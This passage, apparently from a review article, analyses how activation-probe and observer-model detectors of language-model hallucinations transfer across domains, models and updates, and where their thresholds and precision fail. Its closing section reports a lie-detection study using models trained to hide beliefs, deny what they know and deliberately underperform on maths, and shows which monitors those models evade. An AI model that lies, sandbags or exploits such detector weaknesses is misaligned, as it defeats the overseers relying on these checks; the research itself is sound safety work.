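On tasks with only two or three possible answers, a detector can also score well just by recognizing which answer the model gave. Suppose a model judges 100 actions. It calls 60 acceptable and is right about 54 of them, and it calls 40 unacceptable and is right about 20. A classifier that flags every "unacceptable" verdict would flag 20 of the 26 errors and 20 of the 74 right answers, for an AUROC of 0.75. The same classifier would be useless for trivia, and it would score below 0.5 on a task where the errors mostly follow the opposite verdict.

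This might explain some of the paper's strangest results. On Nemotron-Mini-4B, the classifier trained on code had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral questions. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that neurons that predict errors in one domain predict correct answers in another. A shortcut based on the verdict would produce the same reversal. Some test sets were also tiny, with as few as 26 moral questions for Llama-3.1-8B.

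Detectors still transferred poorly between trivia and science, the two domains that most clearly test factual knowledge, with AUROCs of 0.604 and 0.559. But the trivia questions are open-ended and the science questions are multiple choice, so the format changed along with the topic. Detectors transferred best between law and science, which are both multiple choice, with AUROCs on Mistral-7B of 0.873 in one direction and 0.845 in the other. Vaddi and Vaddi attribute this to the structured reasoning both fields require, but the shared format explains it at least as well.

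### From trivia to medicine

Hallucination neurons did much better when every task asked for facts. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, used general trivia, biomedical questions (BioASQ) and Google queries (NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions). These are the AUROC values for Gemma 3 4B:

| Trained on | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
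| TriviaQA | **0.811** | 0.868 | 0.721 |
| BioASQ | 0.626 | **0.969** | 0.646 |
| NQ-Open | 0.684 | 0.809 | **0.702** |

All three classifiers scored highest on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, so the model's errors on those questions seem to be easy to detect. That is probably why even the classifier trained on trivia did better on BioASQ than on trivia. The classifier trained on BioASQ fell from 0.969 on BioASQ to 0.626 on trivia, so what it learned was mostly specific to BioASQ.

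All of these scores are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the researchers sampled ten answers per question and kept only the questions that the model answered correctly every time or never. They also tested transfer on only one small model.

The study also shows that a detector can still rank answers well on new data when its threshold no longer works. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of wrong answers that a detector flags and the share of right answers that it lets through. A detector that gives every answer the same label scores 0.5. On BioASQ, the NQ-Open classifier had a good AUROC, 0.809, but its balanced accuracy was only 0.540. The BioASQ classifier's balanced accuracy was 0.502 on trivia and 0.500 on NQ-Open. Anyone who moves a detector to a new field therefore needs some labelled answers from that field, if only to reset the threshold.

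Two domains can share an error signal even if their classifiers select different neurons. The BioASQ and NQ-Open classifiers had no neurons in common, yet the NQ-Open classifier worked fairly well on BioASQ. Cavus and colleagues found that 19 of the 22 neurons selected for Gemma were strongly correlated with neurons that the classifier had left out. When several neurons carry nearly the same information, the penalty keeps one of them more or less arbitrarily. A detector that uses only nine neurons might transfer worse than one that uses the whole activation, because the correlations it depends on may not hold in another field.

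Neither study gives much reason to use these neurons as a remedy. Vaddi and Vaddi switched them off and the rate of wrong answers changed by 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. When Cavus and colleagues did the same on TriviaQA, Gemma's accuracy fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, compared with 48.2% when they switched off random neurons in the same layers.

For long answers, a change of topic did no visible harm to Obeso and colleagues' probes. They trained on general factual prompts and tested on HealthBench, a set of medical prompts that the probes had not seen:

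| Method and model | General facts | Medical prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.854 | 0.856 |
| Linear probe, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.867 | 0.873 |
| Semantic entropy, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.719 | 0.654 |
| Semantic entropy, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.714 | 0.604 |

Medicine was not entirely new to the probes, since their training prompts covered topics such as how viruses copy their DNA. But the probes kept their accuracy while semantic entropy got worse, and a probe that measured only how settled the model was on an answer should have got worse too. In this case, the activations seem to contain information about errors that is not specific to a topic and that the spread of sampled answers does not capture.

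### New instructions, new wording, new length

Detectors seem to work almost as well when the instructions around a question change. Simhi and colleagues trained a linear probe to separate correct answers from errors the model made despite knowing the answer. They trained it under one of the prompt styles described earlier and tested it under the others. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B, the probe performed less than 5% worse than one trained on the style being tested. The styles caused errors on largely different questions, so the probe had not just memorised which questions go wrong.

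Rewording the content itself reduces detectors' performance more. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) measured how well probes recognise true statements as superficial changes make the text less like the training data. The probes' AUROC started between 0.75 and 0.98 on four datasets and fell on all of them. It fell even for questions the model could answer correctly. Larger models were no more robust, and possibly less so.

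These results are compatible, because Simhi and colleagues varied only the text before the questions. But some instructions matter. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, report that asking the model to evaluate whether a statement is correct changes where the truth signal lies and how well a probe transfers. A developer who rewrites a chatbot's system prompt would be wise to test the detector again.

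Obeso and colleagues found that probes for Llama-3.1-8B transferred better from long answers to short trivia answers than the reverse. On trivia, probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of those trained on trivia. On long answers, probes trained only on trivia were about 0.10 behind those trained on long answers, and adding more trivia did not close the gap. Short answers are much cheaper to label, but training on them alone gave a worse detector for long answers. This may be because a long answer contains many kinds of item, including names, dates and citations, at many points in the text, while a trivia answer usually contains one.

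Obeso and colleagues also trained probes on long factual answers and trivia, then tested them on MATH, a collection of competition math problems. The linear probes had an AUROC of 0.85 on the smaller Llama and 0.86 on the larger. The researchers think this suggests that the probes detect correctness more generally, not only invented names and dates. If so, it would contradict the claim that error signals are specific to a skill.

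The result is weaker than it looks, partly because semantic entropy also scored 0.85 on the smaller model, though only 0.79 on the larger one. The researchers also gave each solution the score of its highest-scoring token. Longer solutions have more chances to contain a high score, and harder problems tend to need longer solutions, so length alone could produce part of the AUROC. In Subhnil and colleagues' tests on mathematical reasoning, a classifier that used only features of the text did nearly as well as a probe. Comparing the probe with solution length would show how much the probe adds.

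### One direction for truth, or several?

These conflicting results are part of an older dispute. A linear probe is a direction in the space of activations, and some researchers argue that a single direction separates true from false on any subject. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that probes trained on simple factual statements also worked on more complex ones, although Vaddi and Vaddi point out that those tests stayed within similar kinds of knowledge. Bürger and colleagues state the position in the title of their 2024 paper, *Truth is universal*. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) offers some support, finding that probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better on the exam questions in MMLU than probes trained on MMLU itself.

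Orgad and colleagues conclude that models represent several distinct kinds of truth, each tied to a skill. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) reports that a probe trained on TruthfulQA, a common choice in earlier work, averaged close to 50% accuracy on eight other datasets.

In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's transfer test, DRIFT did even worse, with an average AUROC of 0.50 over the 30 pairs of different datasets. Its best result was 0.725, when trained on HaluEval and tested on HaluBench. But it also averaged only 0.56 on the datasets it was trained on, so the test is weak evidence about whether a working probe would transfer.

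*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that both sides are partly right. It proposes that some directions in a model's activations track truth in nearly every domain, some in a few domains, and some in only one. A probe trained on a single domain uses whichever directions help there, so it may transfer badly even though a general direction exists.

An example shows how this can happen. Suppose each activation has two numbers. An error raises the first number by 1 in both law and medicine, but it raises the second by 2 in law and lowers it by 2 in medicine. Both numbers also vary randomly, with a standard deviation of 1.

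| Probe trained on | Weights | AUROC in law | AUROC in medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law only | 1 and 2 | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| Law and medicine together | 1 and 0 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The law probe relies mostly on the second number, which is more informative in law, and it ranks medical answers backwards. A probe trained on both fields has to use the first number, which works in both, but less well than a specialised probe works in its own field. Two domains can therefore share a truth direction even if a probe trained on one performs far below chance on the other.

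Ying and colleagues report this pattern in real models. Probes often transferred poorly from one domain to another, but a probe trained on all the domains together did well. A measure of how closely two probes' directions align predicted their transfer almost perfectly (R² = 0.98). Domain-specific directions steered the models more effectively than general ones, so the choice between them also matters for remedies.

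The studies' results conflict less when grouped by what changed between training and testing. The last column shows the drop in score compared with a detector trained on the same kind of data as the test. The row on medical prompts instead shows the change from the score on general facts.

| What changed | From | To | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | One prompt style | Another | Under 5% |
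| Topic, in long answers | General facts | Medical prompts | None |
| Length | Long answers | Short answers | Under 0.05 AUROC |
| Length | Short answers | Long answers | About 0.10 |
| Topic, in short answers | Trivia | Biomedicine | 0.10 |
| Topic, in short answers | Biomedicine | Trivia | 0.19 |
| Skill, often with format | One of six domains | Another | 0.22 on average |

Detectors lose the most performance when the test questions require a different skill from the training questions, which supports Orgad and colleagues. But the breadth of the training data also seems to matter. Detectors trained on varied material, such as long answers or general trivia, lose less performance on narrower tests than narrowly trained detectors lose on broad ones. The detectors and models differ from row to row, so we can't tell from the table how much each change would reduce a single detector's performance.

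For the law firm, the best starting point would be a probe trained on long answers about many subjects and some labelled legal answers. It might not need many legal answers, since the supervised probes in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's study came close to their best performance on TruthfulQA with about 250 labelled examples. But long legal answers would take far more work to label than TruthfulQA's, where the labels come with the dataset.

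### Do predictions of the error type carry over?

All of these transfer tests measure whether a detector can separate right answers from wrong ones. A system that chooses a remedy by error type also has to recognise the type on unfamiliar questions, and there is much less evidence that detectors can do this. Orgad and colleagues trained and tested their error-type probes only on TriviaQA.

The experiment by Simhi and colleagues on prompt styles comes closest to testing whether a detector can tell error types apart on unfamiliar questions, because its probe is meant to detect one type, errors the model makes despite knowing the answer. But the probe separates these errors from correct answers, not from errors caused by missing knowledge, so a probe that recognised errors in general could pass the same test. The training and test questions also came from the same dataset.

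Even a type probe that transferred perfectly would need adjusting, because the mix of errors changes between datasets. By the counts given earlier for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, the ratio of errors despite knowledge to missing-knowledge errors was 0.112. On Natural Questions, under the same ordinary-request prompts, the model made about 745 errors despite knowledge and lacked the answer to 14,739 questions, a ratio of 0.051. By Bayes' rule,

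odds after reading the activations = odds before × strength of the evidence

Suppose the probe estimates a 50% chance that the model made a TriviaQA error despite knowing the answer. That is odds of 1, and dividing by the base odds of 0.112 gives the evidence a strength of about 8.9. On Natural Questions, where the base odds are 0.051, the same evidence gives odds of 0.051 × 8.9 = 0.45, or a probability of 31%. A router that still treated this score as 50% would resample or steer in many cases where the model needed a document.

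Probes for the error types that are hardest to predict can't lose much accuracy before they are no better than guessing. On Llama-3-8b-instruct, Orgad and colleagues' probe for consistently incorrect answers had an AUROC of 0.64 on the dataset it was trained on. If its AUROC fell by 0.10 on new questions, the same drop that Obeso and colleagues' probes had when moved from short answers to long ones, it would be 0.54, barely better than guessing.

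## Does a detector built for one model work on another?

A company that has trained a probe for its chatbot may want to keep it after switching to a newer model. It could apply the probe's weights to the new model's activations, or keep only the labelled answers and train a new probe on them. It could also keep the old model running as an observer. The observer would read each answer the new model writes, and the old probe would score the observer's activations. Researchers call all three "transfer", but the evidence for them is very uneven:

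| What the company keeps | What it still has to do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The probe's weights | Nothing | No test in the studies below |
| The labelled answers | Run the new model over them and train a new probe | One detailed test |
| The old model and its probe | Run the old model over every new answer | Several studies |

### Why the weights don't carry over

Each of a probe's weights applies to a specific position in a model's activations, which are a list of numbers. Qwen2.5 3B's activations have 2,048 entries and Qwen2.5 14B's have 5,120, so a probe built for one doesn't fit the other. Even when the lists are the same length, two models usually store the same information in different positions.

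Suppose two models encode errors equally well in vectors of 4,096 numbers, but one model's vectors are a random rotation of the other's. The weights of a probe trained on the first model would be almost at right angles to the direction that separates errors from correct answers in the second, with a typical cosine of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. If errors and correct answers follow bell curves of equal width, the probe's AUROC would fall from, say, 0.92 on the first model to about 0.5 on the second.

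*Grounding Probes* lists this kind of transfer as untested and predicts that it will fail. Even within the same model, AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16 when the researchers accidentally trained a probe at one numeric precision and ran it at another. Someone could try to learn a mapping between two models' activations by running the same texts through both. But if those texts have labels, training a new probe is probably easier, since it took these researchers less than an hour per model.

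### Reusing labelled answers

Labelling answers is the most laborious part of training a detector, especially when someone has to check long answers against the web. Obeso and colleagues tested whether one model's labelled answers can train a probe for another. They ran Llama-3.1-8B's answers through Mistral-Small-24B and trained a probe on Mistral's activations. Its AUROC was within 0.02 of that of a probe trained on Mistral's own answers. They also pooled labelled answers from five models to train their main Llama probes.

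By contrast, Simhi and colleagues mention an experiment in which a probe trained on a general dataset was worse at detecting a model's own hallucinations than one trained on data built for that model. They give no figures in the main discussion, so the size of the difference is unclear.

The two results may differ because their labels describe different things. An invented citation in Llama's answer is still invented when Mistral processes it, but a label such as "error despite knowledge" describes Llama. Mistral may lack the fact, or it may have the fact and never make that mistake. A company could therefore reuse labels for right and wrong answers, but it would have to test the new model to label its error types.

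### Observers on questions answered from memory

Obeso and colleagues also directly tested models as observers of other models' text. For each of five models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, they trained a LoRA probe on that model's own long answers. They then ran each model, with its probe, on the other four models' answers. The probe's AUROC on those answers was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on its own model's text.

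Probes on larger models did better whichever model had written the text. All the probes did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because those models state facts that a smaller model reading the text can't recognise. The researchers point out that probes on larger models may also have done better because they had more adjustable values, since the same settings give a larger model larger adapters.

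In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) found a similar pattern on short trivia answers. Their detector inserts a few trainable vectors into the input of an otherwise frozen model and puts a linear probe on the resulting activations. They trained a separate detector on the TriviaQA answers of each of three Qwen3 models (0.6, 8 and 32 billion parameters), then used each detector to score the other models' answers. In a second test, they replaced the smallest model with Gemma 3 12B, a model from another family.

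Each detector generally did best on answers from the model it was built on, so using the model that wrote the answer does help somewhat. But for any given set of answers, the best detector was usually the one built on Qwen3 32B, whichever model had written them. Detectors built on smaller models had more trouble with answers from stronger models. Mrykhin and Malykh conclude that the size of the detector's model matters more than whether that model wrote the answer.

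Size may matter here partly because of the trainable vectors. When each model processed its own answers, a plain linear probe had an AUROC of 0.766 on the smallest model and 0.755 on the largest. With the trainable vectors, the AUROC was 0.793 on the smallest and 0.868 on the largest. Larger models have longer vectors and so more values to train, which also complicates Obeso and colleagues' comparison.

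### Observers that can check a document

An observer model's task is easier when the answer is supposed to follow from a document, because the observer can read the document too. In *Grounding Probes*, the observer reads the retrieved passages, the question and the finished answer. The probe averages the observer's activations over the answer's tokens at a middle layer, compresses the result to 512 numbers and applies logistic regression.

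The researchers trained the probe on 15,090 answers from RAGTruth, the collection with expert labels for unsupported statements. On 2,700 test answers, the AUROC was 0.879 with a 3-billion-parameter observer and 0.894 with a 14-billion-parameter one. The answers came from six models, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and the researchers used one probe for all of them.

All six models had also contributed answers to the training data, so the researchers retrained the probe with one model's answers left out at a time. This is a weak test by itself, because the other five models' answers to the same prompts stay in the training data, so the researchers also removed every answer to the test prompts. The average AUROC changed by −0.003 (interval −0.018 to +0.013), so AUROC seems to drop by at most about 0.02 when the answers come from a model that wasn't in the training data. But all six models date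 from 2023, and a current model's mistakes may look different.

In *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026) tried seven observer models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. They measured features such as how strongly each part of the observer attends to the source document. The observers' best AUROCs on RAGTruth ranged only from 0.814 to 0.837, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama slightly beat an 8-billion-parameter one.

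The similar scores don't prove that small observers contribute as much as large ones, because all seven systems share three text features: the score of a separate text-based hallucination detector, the answer's length, and its word overlap with the source. Singh and colleagues report that attention features account for over 88% of the feature importance in one of their classifiers. But by their formula, attention features make up 85% to 96% of all the features, so the 88% figure is little help in judging how much the few text features contribute.

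Their table of results by author can't show that the detector works for every author either, because the processed data did not record who wrote each answer. The table lists GPT-4, Mistral and others, but the limitations section says these groups are synthetic.

*External Observers May See More Clearly* makes the boldest claim, that a different model can find where a hallucination begins better than the model that wrote it. In the main test, SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, read answers written by Mistral-7B. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average share of warnings that are correct as the detector catches more of these starting points. Guessing would score 0.005.

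| Classifier applied to the activations | Mistral reads its own text | SmolLM2 reads Mistral's text |
|---|---|---|
| Each token on its own | 0.172 | 0.130 |
| Recurrent network | 0.205 | 0.193 |
| Recurrent network with label-order rules | 0.172 | 0.227 |
| The same, with attention | 0.221 | 0.242 |
| BERT encoder with label-order rules | 0.043 | 0.079 |

The best outside score beats the best inside score by 0.021, on a test with only 57 starting points and one random seed. In a separate check on SmolLM2's own text, reading a random set of layers instead of the selected ones changed the simplest classifier's score from 0.330 to 0.380. The result is therefore compatible with a tie, though even a tie would be notable because the observer is a quarter of the size of the model that wrote the text.

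### Chance or 0.89 on the same dataset?

Hussain and Kantarcioglu's supervised probes scored no better than chance on RAGTruth, while *Grounding Probes* reports up to 0.894. These are the main differences:

| | Chance result | 0.89 result |
|---|---|---|
| Answers for training | About 400 | 15,090 |
| Answers for testing | About 100 | 2,700 |
| Share with hallucinations | 31% | 35% |
| Labels | Human experts | Human experts |
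| Model that reads the answers | Llama-3.3-70B, in 4-bit precision | Four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, in 16-bit precision |
| Numbers per answer that the probe uses | 8,192 or 49,164 | 512 |
| AUROC | 0.46 and 0.47 | 0.879 to 0.894 |

The small test set can't explain the gap. With about 31 hallucinated and 69 faithful answers, guessing would usually give an AUROC between 0.38 and 0.62. A score of 0.47 therefore can't distinguish a slightly useful detector from guessing, but a detector with a true AUROC of 0.89 would be very unlikely to score that low.

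Pooling answers across models and tasks explains part of this. In the full test set, GPT-4 hallucinated in 9% of its answers and Mistral-7B in 56%. A detector that only recognised which model wrote an answer, and ranked answers by that model's hallucination rate, would have an AUROC of 0.72 on the pooled answers but 0.5 on any single model's answers. Hallucination rates also differ between tasks, from 18% to 64%, and a detector that only recognised the task would score about 0.73.

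*Grounding Probes* warns about this. Its best probe's AUROC falls from 0.894 to 0.857 when averaged over authors and to 0.859 when averaged over tasks. Each average removes only one of the two advantages, so the score for a single author on a single task could be lower still, though it would have to fall much further to reach chance (0.5).

The amount of training data is a more promising explanation. Without compression or stronger regularisation, the probes in *Grounding Probes* nearly memorised their 15,090 training answers, and their test AUROC was only 0.79 to 0.85. Hussain and Kantarcioglu had far fewer answers, and DRIFT represented each one with about 120 times as many numbers as there were training examples. Their results on RAGTruth were unstable even with all 400 training answers. But the same probes did well on HaluBench with as few as 20 examples, so a small sample hurts only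 if the signal is also hard to find.

The labels may also be a problem, since they belong to answers by older models. If Llama-3.3-70B wrote new answers and the researchers paired them with the old labels, we would expect a result near chance. It is unclear from Hussain and Kantarcioglu's paper whether this happened. The good results on HaluBench, which the paper also describes as freely written, are evidence against it.

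Other results suggest that chance-level performance is the exception. Singh and colleagues found AUROCs above 0.8 after training on about 10,500 RAGTruth answers. *Grounding Probes* also cites a 2025 paper in which Azaria and Mitchell's design scored 0.803 on RAGTruth answers by Llama models, whereas Hussain and Kantarcioglu reported 0.46 for the same design. Training the *Grounding Probes* detector on 400 randomly chosen answers would show how much of the disagreement comes from sample size.

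### What an outsider can detect

An observer can match the author partly because a language model keeps no private memory of writing an answer. If it reads the same prompt and answer again, it computes the same activations as when it wrote the answer, apart from small numerical differences. Any advantage the author has must therefore come from its weights, including the facts and habits it has learned. Another model trained on much of the same web text will have learned many of the same facts.

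If a probe on an observer model detects errors about as well as a probe on the model that wrote the text, much of the signal must come from the text or from knowledge the two models share, not mainly from the writing model's internal state. On RAGTruth, the text seems to be enough. LettuceDetect, a fine-tuned text classifier with 396 million parameters, was trained on the same labels and had an AUROC of 0.864, only 0.03 below the best observer probe. Averaging the two scores raised the AUROC to 0.924, so each detects some errors that the other misses.

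The effect of observer size also fits this account. Larger observers did better on answers from memory, as expected if detection there depends on facts stored in the observer. In *Grounding Probes*, an observer nearly five times as large scored only 0.015 higher when the document was available.

These results don't rule out a signal found only in the model that wrote the answer. Mrykhin and Malykh's detectors had some advantage on answers from the models they were built for. Neither study of answers from memory compares its probes with a classifier trained on the text alone, so we can't tell whether the probes rely on knowledge the models share or on telltale phrasing. An invented citation may be recognizable as invented to any model trained on many real ones.

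### Shared facts, different errors

Simhi and colleagues found that when models make errors despite knowing the answer, different models mostly do so on different questions. Of the questions that two models both knew and at least one got wrong, both got only 9% to 16% wrong. This seems to be evidence against a detector built for one model working on another.

If two models make equally many errors, an overlap of 0.09 to 0.16 means each shares 17% to 28% of its errors with the other. This is more than chance would produce, since two models that each erred on a random 5% of the questions would have an overlap of about 0.03. But when one model gets a question wrong despite knowing the answer, the other usually answers it correctly.

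Llama and the observer model mostly make errors on different questions, which makes the observer more useful once the answer is written. For example, when Llama names the Arctic fox as Greenland's national animal, an observer that reliably answers "polar bear" is well placed to detect the error. Before the answer is written, the difference is a disadvantage. The observer's activations over the question may show whether the observer is about to make an error, but that is a poor guide to whether Llama will.

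Identifying the kind of error the author made is also harder for an observer. An observer that knows about the polar bear may represent the right answer whether or not Llama knew it. The best signal is the observer's own knowledge, because the models know many of the same facts, with an overlap of about 0.82 on TriviaQA and 0.64 on Natural Questions.

On TriviaQA, an overlap of 0.82 implies that Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both know roughly 14,100 facts. At the 5% error rate under ordinary-request prompts, Llama would get about 735 of these wrong. Mistral also knows roughly 1,400 facts that Llama doesn't reliably know. So when Llama gives a wrong answer and Mistral knows the right one, there is a 35% to 57% chance that Llama knew it too, depending on how many of those 1,400 facts Llama sometimes gets right.

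That is a big improvement on the 10% for Llama's errors in general. But in the earlier example of choosing a remedy, resampling beat abstaining only when the chance that the model had the fact was above 87%. The estimate also assumes the observer's knowledge can be read perfectly from its activations.

Telling missing knowledge from misused knowledge may therefore require activations from the model that made the error, because the difference lies in that model's weights and how it used them. None of these studies tested this by training an observer model to predict the error type. A direct test would compare probes on the two models' activations, using the same set of labelled errors.

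### Observers for closed models

Customers of a closed model can use a probe only through an observer model. In *Grounding Probes*, this added 0.06 to 0.2 seconds per answer on a data-centre GPU. Probing the observers worked much better than asking them whether an answer contained unsupported statements, which gave AUROCs of 0.42 to 0.73. But the researchers tried only one prompt, and the probe was trained on thousands of labelled answers.

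The results for closed models are weaker than the headline figure. The best observer had an AUROC of 0.811 on GPT-4's answers and 0.824 on GPT-3.5's, the lowest two scores among the six models that wrote the answers. Hallucinations are also rarer in these answers, so there are more false alarms for each correct warning. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 10% of GPT-4's faithful answers (about 41) would catch about 20 of the 42 hallucinated ones, so about two in three warnings would be false.

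Observers may do even worse on the strongest closed models, because in both studies of answers from memory, small observers had more trouble with text from larger models. They may also do worse on unfamiliar material. Singh and colleagues tested their seven observers on LLM-AggreFact, a collection they had not used for training, and all of them did worse than MiniCheck, a text-based fact checker, with balanced accuracy of 67% to 70% compared with MiniCheck's 75%. They attribute this to training on source documents cut to 1,200 characters, while those in LLM-AggreFact averaged about 3,000.

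An observer can also work with the closed model. In *Reasoning Denoiser* (2026), Qwen3-32B reads another model's written reasoning and uses its own attention and activations to pick out the steps that matter. The original model then receives the shortened reasoning and states how certain it is. This improved detection for both models tested on all four benchmarks, including by about 8% for Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA. It achieved most of the gain that came from using the original model's own activations. Both tested models were open but treated as closed, and the method needs the full reasoning, which a provider may not show.

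A customer can find out what kind of error a closed model made by questioning it again. Kim and colleagues' rewording test needs only text, so an observer could flag suspicious answers and the system could try ten rewordings of each flagged question. At the rates estimated for GPT-4, the observer would flag about 61 of 450 answers. Testing them would take about 610 more calls to the closed model, bringing the total to about 1,060, more than twice the 450 needed to answer each question once.

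## How far can these detectors be trusted as safety tools?

Suppose a chatbot writes a million answers and 5% of them contain a hallucination. A detector that catches 80% of the hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 10% of the others will flag 40,000 answers correctly and 95,000 incorrectly. Only about 30% of its flags will be right, and 10,000 hallucinated answers will still reach users unflagged.

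This detector is good by the standards of published research. If its scores follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is about 0.93, compared with 0.87 for Obeso and colleagues' linear probe on long answers. It raises so many false alarms because correct answers outnumber hallucinated ones by 19 to 1.

### When errors become rare

The share of warnings that are right is called precision. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) gives the formula

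precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of answers that are hallucinated, R is the detector's recall and F is its false-positive rate. The table keeps R at 80% and F at 10%, and changes only the hallucination rate:

| Hallucinated answers | True alarms per million answers | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 160,000 | 80,000 | 67% |
| 5% | 40,000 | 95,000 | 30% |
| 1% | 8,000 | 99,000 | 7% |
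| 0.1% | 800 | 99,900 | 0.8% |

AUROC is the same in every row. If a better model cuts the hallucination rate from 5% to 0.1%, true alarms fall by 98% but total alarms fall by only a quarter. Almost all the remaining alarms are then false, and anyone who has to check them will probably stop taking them seriously.

The operator can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the detector then misses more errors. With the same bell curves, a threshold that gives a false-positive rate of 1% has a recall of about 42%. At a hallucination rate of 5%, precision then rises to 69%, but the detector misses 29,000 hallucinated answers. At a hallucination rate of 1%, precision is only 30% with this stricter threshold.

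Tools that check text without reading a model's activations have the same problem. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests systems that look for fabricated citations in academic papers. If 2% of references are fabricated, about 24 of every 25 references that GPT-5.1 flags are genuine. The formula above implies that GPT-5.1 was only about twice as likely to flag a fabricated reference as a genuine one.

False alarms also accumulate when one task gives a detector many chances to raise them. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that a 5% false-positive rate per step becomes

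1 − (1 − 0.05)^10 = 40%

over ten steps, if the steps are independent. Over twenty steps, it becomes 64%. Real steps are probably not independent, and if the same safe tasks keep setting off the alarm, the rate per task will be lower. But an operator who tests a detector on single steps can't tell how often it will interrupt a whole task.

### Thresholds that stop working

The arithmetic so far assumes that the false-positive rate stays where the operator set it. In practice the rate often changes, and the change may not show up in AUROC. If every score rises by the same amount, AUROC stays the same, but a fixed threshold will flag more answers. For example, if correct answers' scores follow a bell curve and the threshold flags 1% of them, a rise of 1.3 standard deviations makes it flag 15%.

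*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) found a change of almost exactly this size in probes that detect harmful prompts, not hallucinations. Shire and Kim set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the language model with a later version without changing the probe or threshold. In 18 tests on 16 such updates, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one.

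Replacing the base version of Mistral-7B with the version trained to follow instructions raised the false-positive rate the most, from 1.0% to 15.1%, while AUROC fell by less than 0.006. The probe also caught 79% of harmful prompts, up from 40%. But if 5% of prompts were harmful, its precision would have dropped from about 67% to 22%.

A later update of the same model, from Mistral-7B-Instruct version 0.1 to 0.2, caused the opposite failure. The share of harmful prompts the probe detected fell from 74% to 37%, while AUROC again hardly changed (0.978 to 0.973). This failure is more dangerous because an operator who sees fewer alarms may conclude there is less to worry about.

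A probe's weights don't carry over to an unrelated model. They can still rank prompts well on a new version of the same model, but the old threshold no longer works.

A detector's threshold can also become unreliable when the subject changes. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) fitted a compliance detector on each of 20 domains and tested it on the others. The average AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.952 on the original domain to 0.943 on a new one. A threshold set for 5% false positives gave a median false positive rate of 7% on other domains, which is tolerable, but the rate was at least 26% in the worst twentieth of cases.

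Changes in the serving software seem to matter less. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 probes under one configuration and ran them under others with different batch sizes and numerical precision. The rankings held, but 2.8% of individual verdicts flipped during generation, mostly where the model had also written different tokens. This result is more reassuring than that of *Grounding Probes*, which reported losses after a mismatch in precision.

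A detector of harmful prompts is easy to repair after a model update. Shire and Kim ran their stored harmless prompts through the updated model and set the threshold again, which brought the false-positive rate back to its target in all nine tests in the first half of their study. They could reuse the prompts because a harmless prompt is still harmless after an update. A hallucination detector is harder to repair this way because the updated model will write different answers, and someone has to check which of them are correct.

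A stricter limit on the false-positive rate requires more labelled answers. Suppose the operator sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent correct answers. The chance that the true false-positive rate is above α is then at most (1 − α)^m. To be 95% sure of staying within the limit, the operator needs 59 such answers for a 5% limit and 299 for a 1% limit. One of Gao's tests had only 23 independent safe cases, too few even for a 10% limit, so the system set no threshold.

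A detector can meet this requirement and still not be useful. The guarantee covers only chance error in the sample, so it no longer applies if users start asking different questions.

### Honest errors and lies

Most of the errors studied in this literature are honest, meaning that the model isn't hiding a different answer. A lie is usually defined as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. A detector of honest errors may miss lies, because a model that lies about a fact it has learned may show no signs of missing knowledge. A lie detector may also miss errors that come from falsehoods the model has learned.

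The largest study of lie detectors is *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The researchers first studied models instructed to lie. They asked 31 open-weight models, with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They then asked again with one of 64 prompts that encouraged lying or one of 64 that encouraged honesty.

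They tested four detectors. GPT-5.5 Pro read the transcript, including the model's written reasoning, and judged whether the model had lied. A second detector asked the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and looked for a pattern in the probabilities of its replies. The other two were activation probes. The Apollo probe read the statement, while the Did-You-Lie probe read the model's reply when it was asked whether it had just lied. All four worked better on more capable models, with correlations between capability and accuracy of 0.41 to 0.71.

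The second part of the study used 13 models trained to hide something. One assumed the user was a woman and chose French word endings to match, but denied knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately did badly on maths questions in English. To check that the hidden beliefs were real, the researchers kept only training examples in which the written reasoning showed the belief, then tested some of the models on unfamiliar tasks. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new questions.

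On these models, the detectors that had looked good on prompted lies did much worse:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained models | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge that read the written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The comparison favours this judge because the researchers selected for lies that were visible in the reasoning.

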